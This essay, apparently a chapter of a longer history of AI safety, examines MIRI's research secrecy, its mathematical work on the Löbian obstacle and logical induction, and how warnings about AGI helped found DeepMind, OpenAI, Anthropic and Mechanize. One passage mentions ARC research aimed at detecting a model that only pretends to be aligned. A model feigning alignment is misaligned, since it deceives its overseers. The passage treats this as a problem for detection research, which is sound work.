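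The caution extended to private conversations with other alignment researchers. *I Would Have Solved Alignment* quotes an unnamed insider's explanation. Soares and Yudkowsky had a way of thinking that was supposedly good for capabilities as well as alignment. If they discussed their work, other alignment researchers might learn this way of thinking and take it to OpenAI, which would use it to build stronger models. The insider later judged that "we didn't have enough evidence to believe this, and should have shared more."

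That judgement seems reasonable, since the secrecy would have helped only if every step in the story were true. The main advances behind ChatGPT also came from outside alignment research. A comment on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* notes that mainstream language researchers at Google invented the transformer, the network design that GPT models use, and that OpenAI's work on training it to predict text had nothing to do with alignment.

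Secrecy makes more sense for a particular idea that could be important. A commenter on *I Would Have Solved Alignment* imagines a researcher with an idea that, if correct, people will have to discover on the way to AGI. She can work on it privately until someone else publishes it, then discuss it freely without having hastened AGI. The commenter does this himself, but finds it stressful and never knows whether he has decided correctly.

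When a researcher withholds a safety idea because it could also speed up capabilities, other safety researchers can't check it or build on it, and they may need the part she withholds. Shovelain and Mckernon of Convergence Analysis suggest a compromise for interpretability, sharing risky results only with selected people. This keeps some of the benefits of discussion, but someone at an AI company eventually has to know about a safety method for the company to use it.

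Keeping research secret also helps little with methods like training on human feedback, because their commercial value is obvious once a company uses them. Even if nobody had published the technique, OpenAI would have gained customers by using it, and its rivals would have seen that customers wanted a chatbot that follows instructions.

Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that MIRI's decision to withhold results was useful at least because it would provide data on the consequences. But those consequences are hard for outsiders to judge, because they can't see the unpublished results and so can't tell how much the results would have helped AI companies or other safety researchers.

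## From pessimism about control to basic mathematics

MIRI's secrecy affected a few years of research at one small organisation. Its critics have a broader complaint, which also applies to the work it published. They say that fear of AGI draws capable people into abstract mathematics while others build AGI. This diversion argument goes:

1. Some researchers conclude that people would probably lose control of any AGI built with foreseeable methods.
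2. Able people who accept this refuse to build one.
3. They look for a guarantee that an AGI would stay under control or share human goals.
4. No existing theory could provide that guarantee, so they start with the basics, such as logic and decision theory (the study of how an agent should choose).
5. People without these fears build AGI in the meantime, and the theory comes too late or doesn't fit what they build.

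Someone can accept the first two steps without taking the third, and instead train language models to be more honest or campaign for a treaty. Whether pessimists end up in mathematics therefore has to be judged from what they have done. MIRI is the best case to examine because it has tried most of the options and written down its reasons.

### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

Ben Goertzel, who worked on OpenCog, made an early version of the argument in a 2010 essay on the website of IEET, a technology think tank. He knew MIRI well. MIRI and his own company had both funded the start of OpenCog in 2008, and for a time he held the title of MIRI's director of research.

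His target was the claim that building advanced AGI without a "provably non-dangerous" design would very probably end the human race. He called this the Scary Idea. He couldn't find a clear argument for it anywhere, so he put one together from things MIRI's supporters had told him:

- A mind picked at random from all possible minds probably wouldn't care about people.
- Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values could soon drift towards values that leave no room for people.
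- An AGI above a certain level may improve itself extremely fast, in a "hard takeoff" that nobody could stop.
- Unless its design is provably safe, an AGI that goes through a hard takeoff will probably not respect people's right to exist.

Goertzel found the claim about random minds fairly plausible but doubted the rest. Human values have already changed many times, which suggested to him that they are robust. He expected progress to be gradual until an AGI had obviously reached the level of a very intelligent person, and thought a hard takeoff was possible only after that.

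He also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe. A proof about a computer program applies to a real machine only if certain assumptions about physics hold, and physicists sometimes revise those. Nobody knows how to write "safe" or "friendly" as an exact formula. He suspected that any system that achieves intelligence with a realistic amount of computing power will be partly unpredictable. He had sketched a design, GOLEM, that he considered closer to provable safety than anything MIRI had made public, but it would have needed an impractical amount of computing power.

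Goertzel then concluded that anyone who fully accepts the Scary Idea shouldn't work on practical AGI projects or publish theory about how to build one, and should look for a provably good design instead. This is the middle step of the diversion argument. He wrote that this was why MIRI's researchers weren't doing any practical AGI work. He already preferred developing AGI and its ethics together, as he later proposed with Pitt, and suggested starting with artificial toddlers, video game characters and household robots. People could then decide whether to continue, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over humanity. Some commenters had told him that going ahead without being certain it was safe was like committing the Holocaust. He replied that avoiding AGI was like killing his grandmother, since AGI could cure diseases.

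Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, debated Goertzel two years later. In Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012), *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, they agree that AGI is likely this century, that it could destroy humanity, and that a good outcome will take careful effort. They disagree about how to reason. Muehlhauser treats probability theory and decision theory as an ideal that real minds can approximate. Goertzel objects that the mathematical arguments for this ideal assume far more computing power than any real mind has.

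They also disagree about goals. Goertzel feels that reshaping every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse would be a stupid goal, even for a system good at achieving it. Muehlhauser replies that it is stupid only to someone with different goals. The disagreement matters for the Scary Idea because Goertzel thought great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with other minds, and if Muehlhauser is right, nobody can count on that.

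Yudkowsky later dropped the demand for provable alignment. In *AGI Ruin*, he says he would accept an AGI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people if it could do something decisive enough to end the danger. This answers Goertzel's objection that proof is impossible, but not his claim that people learn more from early systems than from theory alone. Events since 2010 have partly followed Goertzel's plan. Companies have built early systems, and researchers study their behavior. But the companies have gone on to build stronger ones without a solid theory or the collective decision he described.

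### MIRI's changes of plan

Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000 to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that a more intelligent system would also be more moral. When Yudkowsky first looked into how to make an AI friendly, he decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, recounts this history in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*.

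MIRI didn't turn to mathematics for another ten years. From about 2006 to 2012, it mostly built up communities of people interested in extinction risks and in clear thinking. MIRI (2013) then announced that it would put less effort into public outreach and concentrate on "Friendly AI math research". Its leaders had spent dozens of hours planning this and consulted more than 20 outside advisers. MIRI also gave up rationality training and an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. MIRI's *2013 in Review* estimates that MIRI published about as much Friendly AI research that year as in all earlier years combined.

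The reasons MIRI's leaders gave only partly match the diversion argument. In *10-27-2013 conversation about MIRI strategy*, a transcript from the large grantmaker Open Philanthropy, someone at MIRI explains why he came to favor technical research in early 2013. He thought somebody had to start making technical progress "since no one else will", and he expected the research to produce strategic insights he couldn't get any other way.

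Mathematics also won respect faster. In *Greetings from The Executive Director*, Muehlhauser reports that Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, commented on a draft of MIRI's first mathematical result within hours. Elsewhere, he said that technical research was better than forecasting or philosophy at attracting the most brilliant young people in the world. So MIRI chose mathematics partly to recruit, and wasn't only taking in people who had already given up on practical AI.

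Between 2017 and 2020, MIRI put most of its effort into a set of engineering projects whose results it kept largely private. Soares was most excited about an attempt to find a practical basis for an alignable AI that didn't depend on gradient descent, the method of repeated small adjustments that trains neural networks. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) quotes him as saying the project had "largely failed", since neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced that MIRI was scaling back the research and looking for other approaches. In a discussion under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, an employee calls the push "absolutely the right bet" but says it produced essentially nothing. He dates it to 2020 and 2021, later than Bourgon does.

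The failed project partly fits the diversion argument and partly contradicts it. It was practical engineering by people who wanted to build something, but they were trying to replace the technology the rest of the field was using, just as that technology began to work very well.

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for a better plan and explaining its pessimism in public. In 2023 it made policy its first priority, communication its second and research its third. According to Bourgon, it did this because it had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and because politicians and the public took the danger more seriously after ChatGPT than it had expected. It wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, or at least to prepare an "off switch" in case they later decided to halt it. In a poll of most of its researchers that autumn, the median forecast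 for AGI was nine years away. MIRI now says on its website that the only reasonable response is to stop AI development altogether until someone has solved alignment.

One MIRI staff member objected to the change in a dissent added to Bourgon's post, arguing that research was still what MIRI did best and that technical work could support regulation. A reader thought MIRI would fail to gain much political influence but would "succeed at dissuading people from doing technical research". On this view, telling people that alignment research is hopeless diverts them from it, as mathematics supposedly did.

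### The Löbian obstacle

In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the best-known result of MIRI's mathematical period, which concerns an AI system trying to build a better version of itself.

Suppose that a system called A acts only when it has a proof that the action will achieve its goal, G. It writes its proofs in a formal system, T, which is a set of axioms and rules strong enough to do arithmetic. For any action b, A follows this rule:

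do b only if T proves "if b happens, then G is achieved"

A is thinking about switching on a successor, B, that has the same goal and follows the same rule but searches for proofs much faster. A can't check in advance every action B might take, because then it would have no need for B. It has to approve B on the basis of B's rule, by reasoning like this:

1. If B takes an action, T proves that the action achieves G.
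2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. Therefore B's action achieves G.

A can establish the first line by reading B's code. The second line is the problem, because A also has to prove it in T.

Here □φ means "T proves the statement φ", and → means "if … then". In 1955, the logician Martin Löb showed that if T proves □φ → φ, then T also proves φ. So T can prove that its proofs of φ are trustworthy only if it can already prove φ. If T could do this for every statement, it would prove every statement, including false ones such as 1 = 2.

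Löb's argument uses a sentence, ψ, that refers to itself. It means "if T proves this sentence, then φ". Kurt Gödel had already shown how to construct such sentences in arithmetic. Assume that T proves □φ → φ. Then:

1. Suppose T proves ψ. Since ψ means □ψ → φ, T proves □ψ → φ.
2. T can check its own proofs, so it also proves □ψ. Putting the two together, T proves φ.
3. T can carry out steps 1 and 2 itself, so it proves □ψ → □φ.
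4. By the assumption, T proves □φ → φ, so it also proves □ψ → φ.
5. That is exactly what ψ means, so T proves ψ.
6. T can check that proof, so it proves □ψ. With step 4, this gives φ.

An agent could get around the obstacle by using a stronger proof system than its successor. Let T₂ be T₁ with an added axiom that everything T₁ proves is true, let T₃ extend T₂ in the same way, and so on. An agent using T₂ can approve a successor that uses T₁, but that successor can't approve another agent that uses T₁. An agent that starts with T₁₀₀ can approve a chain of 99 successors, each with a weaker proof system than the one before, but a system that is supposed to keep improving itself needs successors with stronger ones. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described ways to avoid this loss of strength, but each had its own problems.

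### What the mathematicians solved

Other researchers made more progress by giving up certainty. The result Gowers saw, by Christiano and several people at MIRI, concerned a related problem. Alfred Tarski had proved that a sufficiently rich formal language can't define which of its own statements are true. Christiano and the others showed that a system can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, accurate to within any margin of error greater than zero.

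In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and others at MIRI published logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. It works like a market in which a share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement turns out to be true, and the share's price is the system's probability for that statement. The algorithm sets prices so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The system comes to trust its own future probabilities, which is a weaker version of the trust that A needed. Soares counted this work as serious progress on two or three of MIRI's main open problems, though the algorithm is far too slow to run on anything useful.

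Löb's theorem can also help programs cooperate. Suppose two programs can read each other's code, and each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Let φ be the statement that both cooperate. If φ has a proof, both programs can find it and will cooperate, so □φ → φ is true and T can prove it. By Löb's theorem, T therefore proves φ, and the programs cooperate even though each one's cooperation depends on the other's. Andrew Critch extended this result to programs that can search only for proofs up to a certain length, in a paper that MIRI announced in the same 2020 newsletter.

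This work is of little use to people who build neural networks. A language model doesn't choose its actions by proving that they achieve a goal, and nobody can write down its goal as a formula. When a company decides whether to release a new model, it relies on tests, and an AI system deciding whether to trust its successor would probably do the same. Löb's theorem doesn't rule this out, but it doesn't help with the practical problem of deciding how many tests are enough. One early contributor, who is credited in the research on cooperating programs with its main result, later wrote that he saw little connection between agent foundations and the alignment of the AI systems companies are building. He found the field extremely enjoyable as mathematics and philosophy, but disliked people overselling it.

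Some mathematical safety research starts from neural networks. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, wants to describe mathematically the algorithms inside a model while developers are training it. If that worked, developers could in principle notice when a model was only pretending to be aligned, or when its answers looked good for the wrong reasons, and train it not to do either. This is still a research plan, but it fits the systems companies build much better than work on an agent that acts only on proofs does.

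Whether agent foundations could ever help more depends partly on whether a simple theory can describe intelligence. One critic of the field thinks intelligence is too complicated for a theory as simple as those in physics, so any such theory would need wildly unrealistic assumptions. A defender replies that people could have said the same about motion before Newton or living things before Darwin, and that a subject can look messy just because nobody understands it yet. That is a fair reason to let a few people try, but it isn't evidence that they will finish before companies build AGI.

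### Who did the research?

Nobody has counted how many people turned to mathematics because they were pessimistic about control. The closest thing to a count is a description of MIRI's staff in Slate Star Codex's 2014 essay *Tumblr on MIRI*. MIRI then had fourteen employees and associates with "research" in their titles, a couple of whom worked on social and historical questions. Its budget was about $1 million a year, and Google had just paid $400 million for the AI company DeepMind. The essay names five people who had doctorates or were working towards them, four in mathematics and one in computer science. Another researcher had won a gold medal with a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

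MIRI's researchers did perhaps 80 to 200 person-years of work from 2013 to 2020, including the engineering projects. This is a guess that assumes an average of 10 to 25 researchers a year. It leaves out students who learned logic in the hope of joining MIRI, or who worked on similar problems elsewhere, because nobody knows how many there were.

The careers of some better-known researchers are easier to follow:

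| Researcher | Before | At MIRI | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | Software engineer at Google | Mathematics, then leadership | Still at MIRI |
| Paul Christiano | Doctoral student | Probability and truth, as an associate | Human feedback at OpenAI, then ARC |
| Andrew Critch | Trader at Jane Street, a financial firm | Löb's theorem and cooperation | Research at the University of California, Berkeley |
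| Jessica Taylor | Computer science student at Stanford | Led a programme on machine learning from 2016 | Left in 2017 |
| Buck Shlegeris | Software engineer | Research and recruitment | Redwood Research |
| Evan Hubinger | Computer science student | Compared proposals for building safe AI | Anthropic |

Three of the six later did safety research on neural networks, so working at MIRI didn't permanently keep them away from practical problems. But a list of well-known people is a poor sample, because it would leave out someone who spent five years learning set theory, never got a job in safety and went into finance.

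### Did the mathematics waste safety talent?

In 2021, the alignment researcher Adam Shimi criticised MIRI in an angry comment on a discussion between Yudkowsky and others. Yudkowsky had described most alignment research as "mostly fake or pointless or predictable". Shimi answered that MIRI's own mathematics hadn't achieved nearly enough to justify such contempt, and that MIRI's prestige was harming newcomers. People who liked formal work, he said, were drawn to MIRI's problems because nothing else in the field was so formal. Others thought they had to learn a lot of advanced mathematics before they could be useful. Shimi had mentored three such people and thought they could all do good alignment research without it. He also thought MIRI's attitude had put off many machine-learning researchers who might otherwise have taken alignment seriously.

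Soares's colleague Rob Bensinger replied that MIRI didn't have contempt for experiments. Yudkowsky had praised some experimental work, including Redwood's, and thought the whole field was failing, including MIRI. Rohin Shah didn't agree with everything Shimi had written but could see how an outsider might believe it. Nearly all of MIRI's public research was about logic and decision theory. The machine-learning programme Taylor had led was gone, along with the people who worked on it.

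Shimi later apologised for his tone. He had taken Yudkowsky to be accusing people of consciously faking their work, when Yudkowsky probably meant that they were trying to do their best rather than trying to succeed. He also said that attacking MIRI's research had been beside the point. He still thought it a loss when newcomers suited to experiments felt they had to do mathematics, although he now accepted that it might be good for them to question their plans. Another reader regretted the apology because he thought Shimi's original anger had been reasonable.

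Shimi's three students are evidence that the problem existed, but they don't show how common it was. Most of the people Slate Star Codex listed were already mathematicians, so MIRI didn't turn them away from machine learning. It may have drawn them into safety research they would never otherwise have done. The criticism is more convincing for software engineers and for students who hadn't yet specialised.

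How much a researcher gave up by choosing theory over experiments also depends on when she started. In 2013, nobody knew that AGI research would centre on language models, and there were none worth studying. An employee commenting on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* calls the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" because its ideas became basic to how people discuss agency. By 2020, GPT-3 was available, so a newcomer had a much better alternative. Someone who took up decision theory then, because she believed that experiments on real models were pointless, gave up more than someone who had done so in 2013.

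People were already arguing about MIRI's output in 2014. One critic, who had a doctorate in physics and worked in machine learning, counted only six peer-reviewed papers and thirteen conference presentations in its whole history. He said most physics students individually publish as much in about half the time. He found the papers on Löb's theorem interesting, though they had not yet been peer-reviewed. Slate Star Codex replied that MIRI had mainly done outreach until 2013. That was a good answer at the time, but a better test than counting papers is progress towards MIRI's goal of making AGI safe. By its own account, MIRI has made little progress compared with what is needed.

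### Did it keep people from building AGI?

If MIRI's researchers would otherwise have built AGI, their time in mathematics may have delayed it. Goertzel would consider the delay a loss, while Soares would consider it a gain. Both would agree that the researchers' choice matters only if they would have made a difference to progress on AGI.

A rough calculation suggests that MIRI's researchers would have made little difference to when AGI arrives if they had worked on capabilities instead. Suppose that 5,000 people worldwide did capabilities work in an average year from 2013 to 2020, or 40,000 person-years in total. If all of MIRI's 80 to 200 person-years had also gone into capabilities, and its researchers were about as productive as everyone else, they would have added between 0.2% and 0.5% to that total. Over eight years, that would have brought AGI six to fifteen days closer, or one to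 three days if only one in five of them would have gone into AI. The effect could be much larger if one of them would have made a major discovery, but nobody can tell which of them that would have been.

Christiano's career shows how hard it is to tell whether safety concerns slow or speed up capabilities research. He moved from mathematical logic to training AI systems on human feedback, and Habryka believes this work helped bring AGI weeks closer. If Habryka is right, Christiano's move alone may have affected capabilities more than everyone who stayed in mathematics.

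The same 80 to 200 person-years were a tiny part of AI research but a large part of safety research, which hardly existed in 2013. Moving this much effort out of AI would therefore have delayed AGI very little, while misdirecting it within safety could have wasted a good part of the field's early work. Someone who defends the mathematics as a way to slow down AI relies on the smaller effect.

### Could it have hastened AGI?

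Wei Dai, who had been arguing against MIRI's plan to build a Friendly AI since 2004, had the opposite worry, that if MIRI discovered how intelligent agents work, other people could use the discovery to build a dangerous agent. Muehlhauser accepted this in principle. He thought more Friendly AI research would leave humanity better off, except to the extent that published results helped others build unfriendly AI, and he said MIRI was concentrating on work it could safely publish.

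As far as anyone outside the companies can tell, agent foundations research hasn't advanced capabilities. Developers don't need Löb's theorem or logical induction to design or train a language model. This is a weak defence of the research, because it was harmless partly for the same reason it wasn't useful. One commenter points out that people who praise agent foundations for its scientific insight should expect real insight to speed up capabilities too. A defender replies that he thinks it helps alignment far more than capabilities, but admits that this is an intuition he has yet to explain.

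Dai was also afraid that MIRI itself might build the dangerous system. Yudkowsky had usually talked about MIRI, or some equivalent group, creating Friendly AI. Dai thought that a small team working quickly and in secret would miss its own mistakes, and that if only one member was a philosopher, nobody else could check the philosophy. He compared this with cryptography, where experts have sometimes discovered years after publication that the proof behind a "provably secure" method relied on a false assumption, even though cryptography is a simpler subject and thousands of people have a reason to look for flaws. Dai says Taylor told him some time after 2016 that MIRI was recruiting for a serious push towards AGI. He now thinks it was lucky that MIRI's ideas fell so far short.

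MIRI's defenders answer that its plan could fail harmlessly. It started with the theory of agents, rather than by spending a lot of money and computing power on systems nobody understood. If the theory didn't work out, there would be no system to switch on. That is more or less what happened, and it is an advantage over a plan that starts by building the strongest possible model. But the plan was safe only if MIRI could tell when it had failed. A team that wrongly believed it had succeeded would have gone on to build the system, the mistake that worried Dai. The defence also leaves out the years that MIRI's researchers could have spent on something else, and the possibility that its warnings hastened AGI by interesting other people in building it.

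### Who pays for mathematical safety research now?

MIRI is no longer a major source of money or jobs for this kind of mathematics. It now works mostly on communication and on how governments could enforce a halt. MIRI (2024) reported that it had just over two years of reserves and didn't need a formal fundraiser that year. Its 2025 fundraiser, the first since 2019, had a target of $6 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund offered to match the first $1.6 million.

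The British government has become an important funder. Its Advanced Research and Invention Agency budgeted £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme begun in 2024 to find mathematical guarantees about AI systems. In July 2025, the UK AI Security Institute and its partners launched the Alignment Project with about £15 million for research, including work in complexity theory and game theory. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million for technical safety research in early 2025, but only a small part of its call for proposals was for theory. Nobody publishes a total for mathematical work alone, so no one can say whether its share of safety research is growing.

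A graduate student who wants to do mathematics for AI safety in 2026 therefore has more places to apply than she would have had in 2013. She can also choose problems about neural networks, as ARC does.

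## How warnings about AGI helped to start the companies building it

MIRI's warnings about AGI may have helped to start some AI companies, though its mathematics gave them almost nothing they could use. Anyone who warns that AGI could end humanity is also telling people that AGI is possible and would be enormously powerful. Some listeners accept this but doubt the danger. Others believe the whole warning, conclude that somebody will build AGI regardless, and decide that they should be the ones to do it.

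It is fairly easy to show that a founder knew about the warnings, harder to show that they changed what he did, and harder still to show that nobody else would have started a similar company.

### DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Hassabis led it until August 2026, when he was handing over day-to-day control to become chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026).

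Legg had the closest ties to the people warning about AGI. Richard Ngo, a former employee of both DeepMind and OpenAI, writes in *What just happened?* (2026), a critical history of alignment research, that Legg was an early member of LessWrong and gave talks about the danger before he helped found DeepMind. In a 2011 interview, Legg called AI his number one risk for the century, so he was trying to build something he thought could be disastrous.

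By one account, Legg first came across the idea of AGI in a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000. If so, the talk wasn't a warning about AGI, because Yudkowsky hadn't yet turned to alignment. Legg also worked for Ben Goertzel's software company around then, so he could easily have picked up the idea elsewhere.

Yudkowsky's help with funding is better documented. In 2010, he introduced DeepMind's founders to the venture capitalist Peter Thiel, who became their first major investor, according to a profile in DT Next. A *Book Review* of Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* recounts that they met at the Singularity Summit, MIRI's annual conference, where Legg had taken Hassabis to look for funding. Mallaby interviewed Thiel and concluded that Yudkowsky's endorsement meant a lot to Thiel. Thiel had known Yudkowsky for about six years, and DeepMind was the first company Yudkowsky had recommended.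 But Mallaby also says that Luke Nosek, Thiel's partner at the investment firm Founders Fund, did more than Thiel to secure the first investment. Mallaby's account of the company relies heavily on Hassabis, whom he interviewed for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*.

This doesn't show that DeepMind needed Yudkowsky. Its founders already had their plan when they met Thiel, and another investor might have paid for it. Another *Book review* of Mallaby's history says that Thiel liked DeepMind in 2010 partly because it was a contrarian bet, and stopped investing by late 2012 because it had become too expensive and too mainstream. In December 2012, Google, Microsoft and the Chinese company Baidu were bidding against each other for Geoffrey Hinton's tiny neural-network company. If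 DeepMind's founders had failed to raise money in 2010 but kept trying, they could probably have raised it two or three years later.

### OpenAI

Google bought DeepMind in 2014, which gave others a reason to fear that Google would control AGI. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) begins its history of the AI race at Elon Musk's birthday party in July 2015, where the guests included Larry Page, then Google's chief executive. Musk has said that Page once called him a "speciesist" for worrying about what AI might do to people, and that their disagreement was one of his reasons for helping to start OpenAI.

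In two blog posts in early 2015, Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence and recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He thanked several people for reading drafts, including Luke Muehlhauser (then head of MIRI), Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, and the AI researcher Dario Amodei. In May, he emailed Musk that people almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which the two men had announced in December 2015.

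In February 2023, Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up AGI and had been "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI, as quoted in Alton's *The end is nigh*. He added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve a Nobel Peace Prize for this. TIME reported that Altman also posted a selfie with Yudkowsky and the musician Grimes that month.

Altman knows better than almost anyone why he started OpenAI, and his blog posts confirm that he had been reading and talking to people who worried about AGI. But he made the remark about Yudkowsky more than seven years later and didn't explain how Yudkowsky had influenced the decision. Yudkowsky is also one of OpenAI's harshest critics and thinks speeding up AGI is a disaster. There is strong evidence that these ideas influenced OpenAI's founders, but the claim that Yudkowsky himself was critical to the decision rests mainly on Altman's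 word.

Altman has also said that he was trying to start an AGI effort in 2014, when the idea was so far outside the mainstream that people were afraid to talk to him (Fortune, 2025). If hardly anyone else wanted to start such a company, OpenAI would have been hard to replace. But the remark also suggests that Altman wanted to build AGI before he told Musk that somebody had to beat Google. One reader of Ngo's history thinks Altman simply saw a chance to gain power. Even if that is true, the warnings helped him by giving him an argument that appealed to Musk and to researchers who cared about safety.

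In March 2017, fifteen months after OpenAI launched, Open Philanthropy promised it $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy hoped to influence how OpenAI handled safety. It disclosed that Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

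Open Philanthropy's grant made up more than a fifth of the donations OpenAI received, which totaled only about $133 million of the $1 billion its backers had pledged. The grant can't have caused OpenAI's founding, and it probably didn't decide whether the company survived, since Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. Ngo thinks that OpenAI also gained credibility from the association. If respected safety researchers had stayed away, he argues, the rest of the field could more easily have rejected OpenAI's approach.

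### Anthropic

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they disagreed about how to build AGI, and they continued working to build it. Dario Amodei had pushed OpenAI to train larger language models, partly because he thought safety researchers needed them. In 2019, he told the journalist Karen Hao that he wanted a model strong enough to discuss human values with. Ngo recounts that Amodei then led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 specialised chips.

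At the end of 2020, Amodei left OpenAI with several colleagues. OpenAI announced that the group planned a new project, which would probably focus less on products and more on research. Amodei later explained that the group had believed that models would keep improving with more computing power, and that making them larger wasn't enough without work on safety. He also said that continuing to argue with someone else's vision was unproductive, and that it was better to carry out your own with people you trust.

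People worried about AGI founded Anthropic and provided much of its first money. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had supported MIRI for years, led Anthropic's first investment round of $124 million in 2021. He had earlier owned about 1% of DeepMind. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, also invested in Anthropic.

Without the warnings, Anthropic almost certainly wouldn't exist in anything like its present form. We can't tell from this how much sooner AGI will arrive because of Anthropic. If Amodei's group had stayed at OpenAI, they might have built similar models there, though one fewer company would have been competing. Ngo gives Anthropic credit for not releasing its chatbot, Claude, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. But he criticizes Amodei for helping to start the race while at OpenAI, and Anthropic for now treating the race as a reason to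 build stronger models.

### Mechanize

Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett founded Mechanize in April 2025. All three came from Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress and forecasts where it will lead. Mechanize wants to automate all work, and it makes simulated office and programming tasks that AI companies can use to train their models.

Its founders were much less worried about losing control of AI than many of Epoch's supporters were, and they weren't trying to get ahead of a less careful company. They thought full automation would do enormous good and expected it to take decades. In an essay later that year, they argued that people have little choice about whether such a powerful technology arrives, because the incentives to build it are too strong.

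People worried about AGI still helped Mechanize's founders indirectly. Open Philanthropy was the main funder of Epoch, where the founders studied what drives AI progress. It wanted better forecasts so that people could prepare for advanced AI, but the same research is useful to anyone who wants to speed up AI progress. However, the founders could have learned much of this at an AI company, and other start-ups already sell similar training tasks. Mechanize is good evidence that research meant to help people prepare for AGI can also help them build it, but weak evidence that such research has brought AGI much closer.

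### Did safety researchers speed up AI?

Ngo's criticism covers alignment researchers as well as the people worried about AGI who founded or funded AI companies. The researchers planned to advance alignment faster than capabilities, and he thinks they mostly did the opposite. He includes his own time at DeepMind, which he joined in 2018, and at OpenAI, which he joined in 2021.

Ngo's examples from OpenAI are training from human feedback, Amodei's larger models, and WebGPT, a language model that could search the internet. Supporters of WebGPT called it an alignment project because a model that could look things up might be more honest. A member of the team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as WebGPT without the web, since WebGPT already had the question-and-answer format and the training from human feedback.

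At DeepMind, Hassabis doubted that a system could get far by learning from text alone. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who had come from OpenAI, helped persuade the company to take language models seriously. In 2020, he and Jack Rae started Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. Irving then led work on Sparrow, a chatbot that learned from human feedback. Hassabis later admitted that he hadn't expected this training to work, because it seemed too easy.

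Anthropic's first paper described a general-purpose assistant that its researchers had built to study how to make it helpful, honest and harmless. Ngo finds it absurd that they called this tackling alignment directly when they first had to create the assistant that needed aligning.

Ngo worked with many of these people, so he is a valuable witness, but he also relies on memory and private conversations. For example, Mallaby lists Christiano among those who favoured OpenAI's aggressive scaling, but Christiano told Ngo that he hadn't supported scaling up GPT-2. The projects themselves are publicly documented, and they support Ngo's claim that safety researchers did a good deal of important capabilities work.

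It is less clear how much difference this made. Researchers often said that someone else would do the same work if they didn't. Ngo replies that this other person was usually another safety researcher giving the same excuse.

Suppose that three companies with many safety researchers could release a useful chatbot in months 0, 4 and 8, and that no other company could do it before month 30. If only the first company holds back, the chatbot arrives four months later, and if only the second or only the third does, it arrives no later. Each company can truthfully say that it made little difference, even though together they brought the chatbot forward by 30 months. The calculation of one student's net risk also misses this combined effect if many students reason alike. Ngo therefore recommends that people choose as though they were deciding for a much larger group.

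Ngo's argument depends on how long outsiders would have taken to build huge language models. Hao argues in her book *Empire of AI* that only OpenAI could have started the race to build them. Ngo thinks somebody else would eventually have done so, because computing power was getting cheaper. He doesn't claim to know that speeding up AI has been bad for the world, but he is more confident that people who do the opposite of what they set out to do shouldn't be trusted with great power.

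### Would others have raced anyway?

One reply to Ngo is that capabilities were easier to advance than alignment, partly because they are easier to test. If every realistic strategy would have advanced capabilities more than alignment, the result doesn't show that people chose badly. But if capabilities were easier to advance, people could have foreseen the result, which gave them a reason to be more careful about joining AI companies.

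According to the same reply, attention to AGI was always going to attract people who would race to build it. Some people who hear the warnings won't believe them, and others will think they can win the race and use their position to make AGI safer. Founders are likely to come from these two groups, since people who accept the warnings and don't trust themselves with AGI have little reason to start an AGI company.

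*Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a reply to Ngo, argues that the worried researchers probably could not have stopped the race. They would have had to persuade people like Yann LeCun, who led Facebook's AI research and still rejected their arguments in 2024. An agreement between OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic might not have lasted, because other companies could soon have caught up. In July 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 was only one point behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Epoch's index of AI capabilities. A year later, Grok 4, from Musk's company xAI, matched OpenAI's o3.

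This is good evidence that rivals could catch up quickly once they knew what to build, but much weaker evidence that they would have built it without anyone to copy. Meta and xAI could see that chatbots worked and that customers would pay for them. Musk founded xAI only after falling out with the leaders of OpenAI. The leading companies' success may have been one of the main reasons others invested so much.

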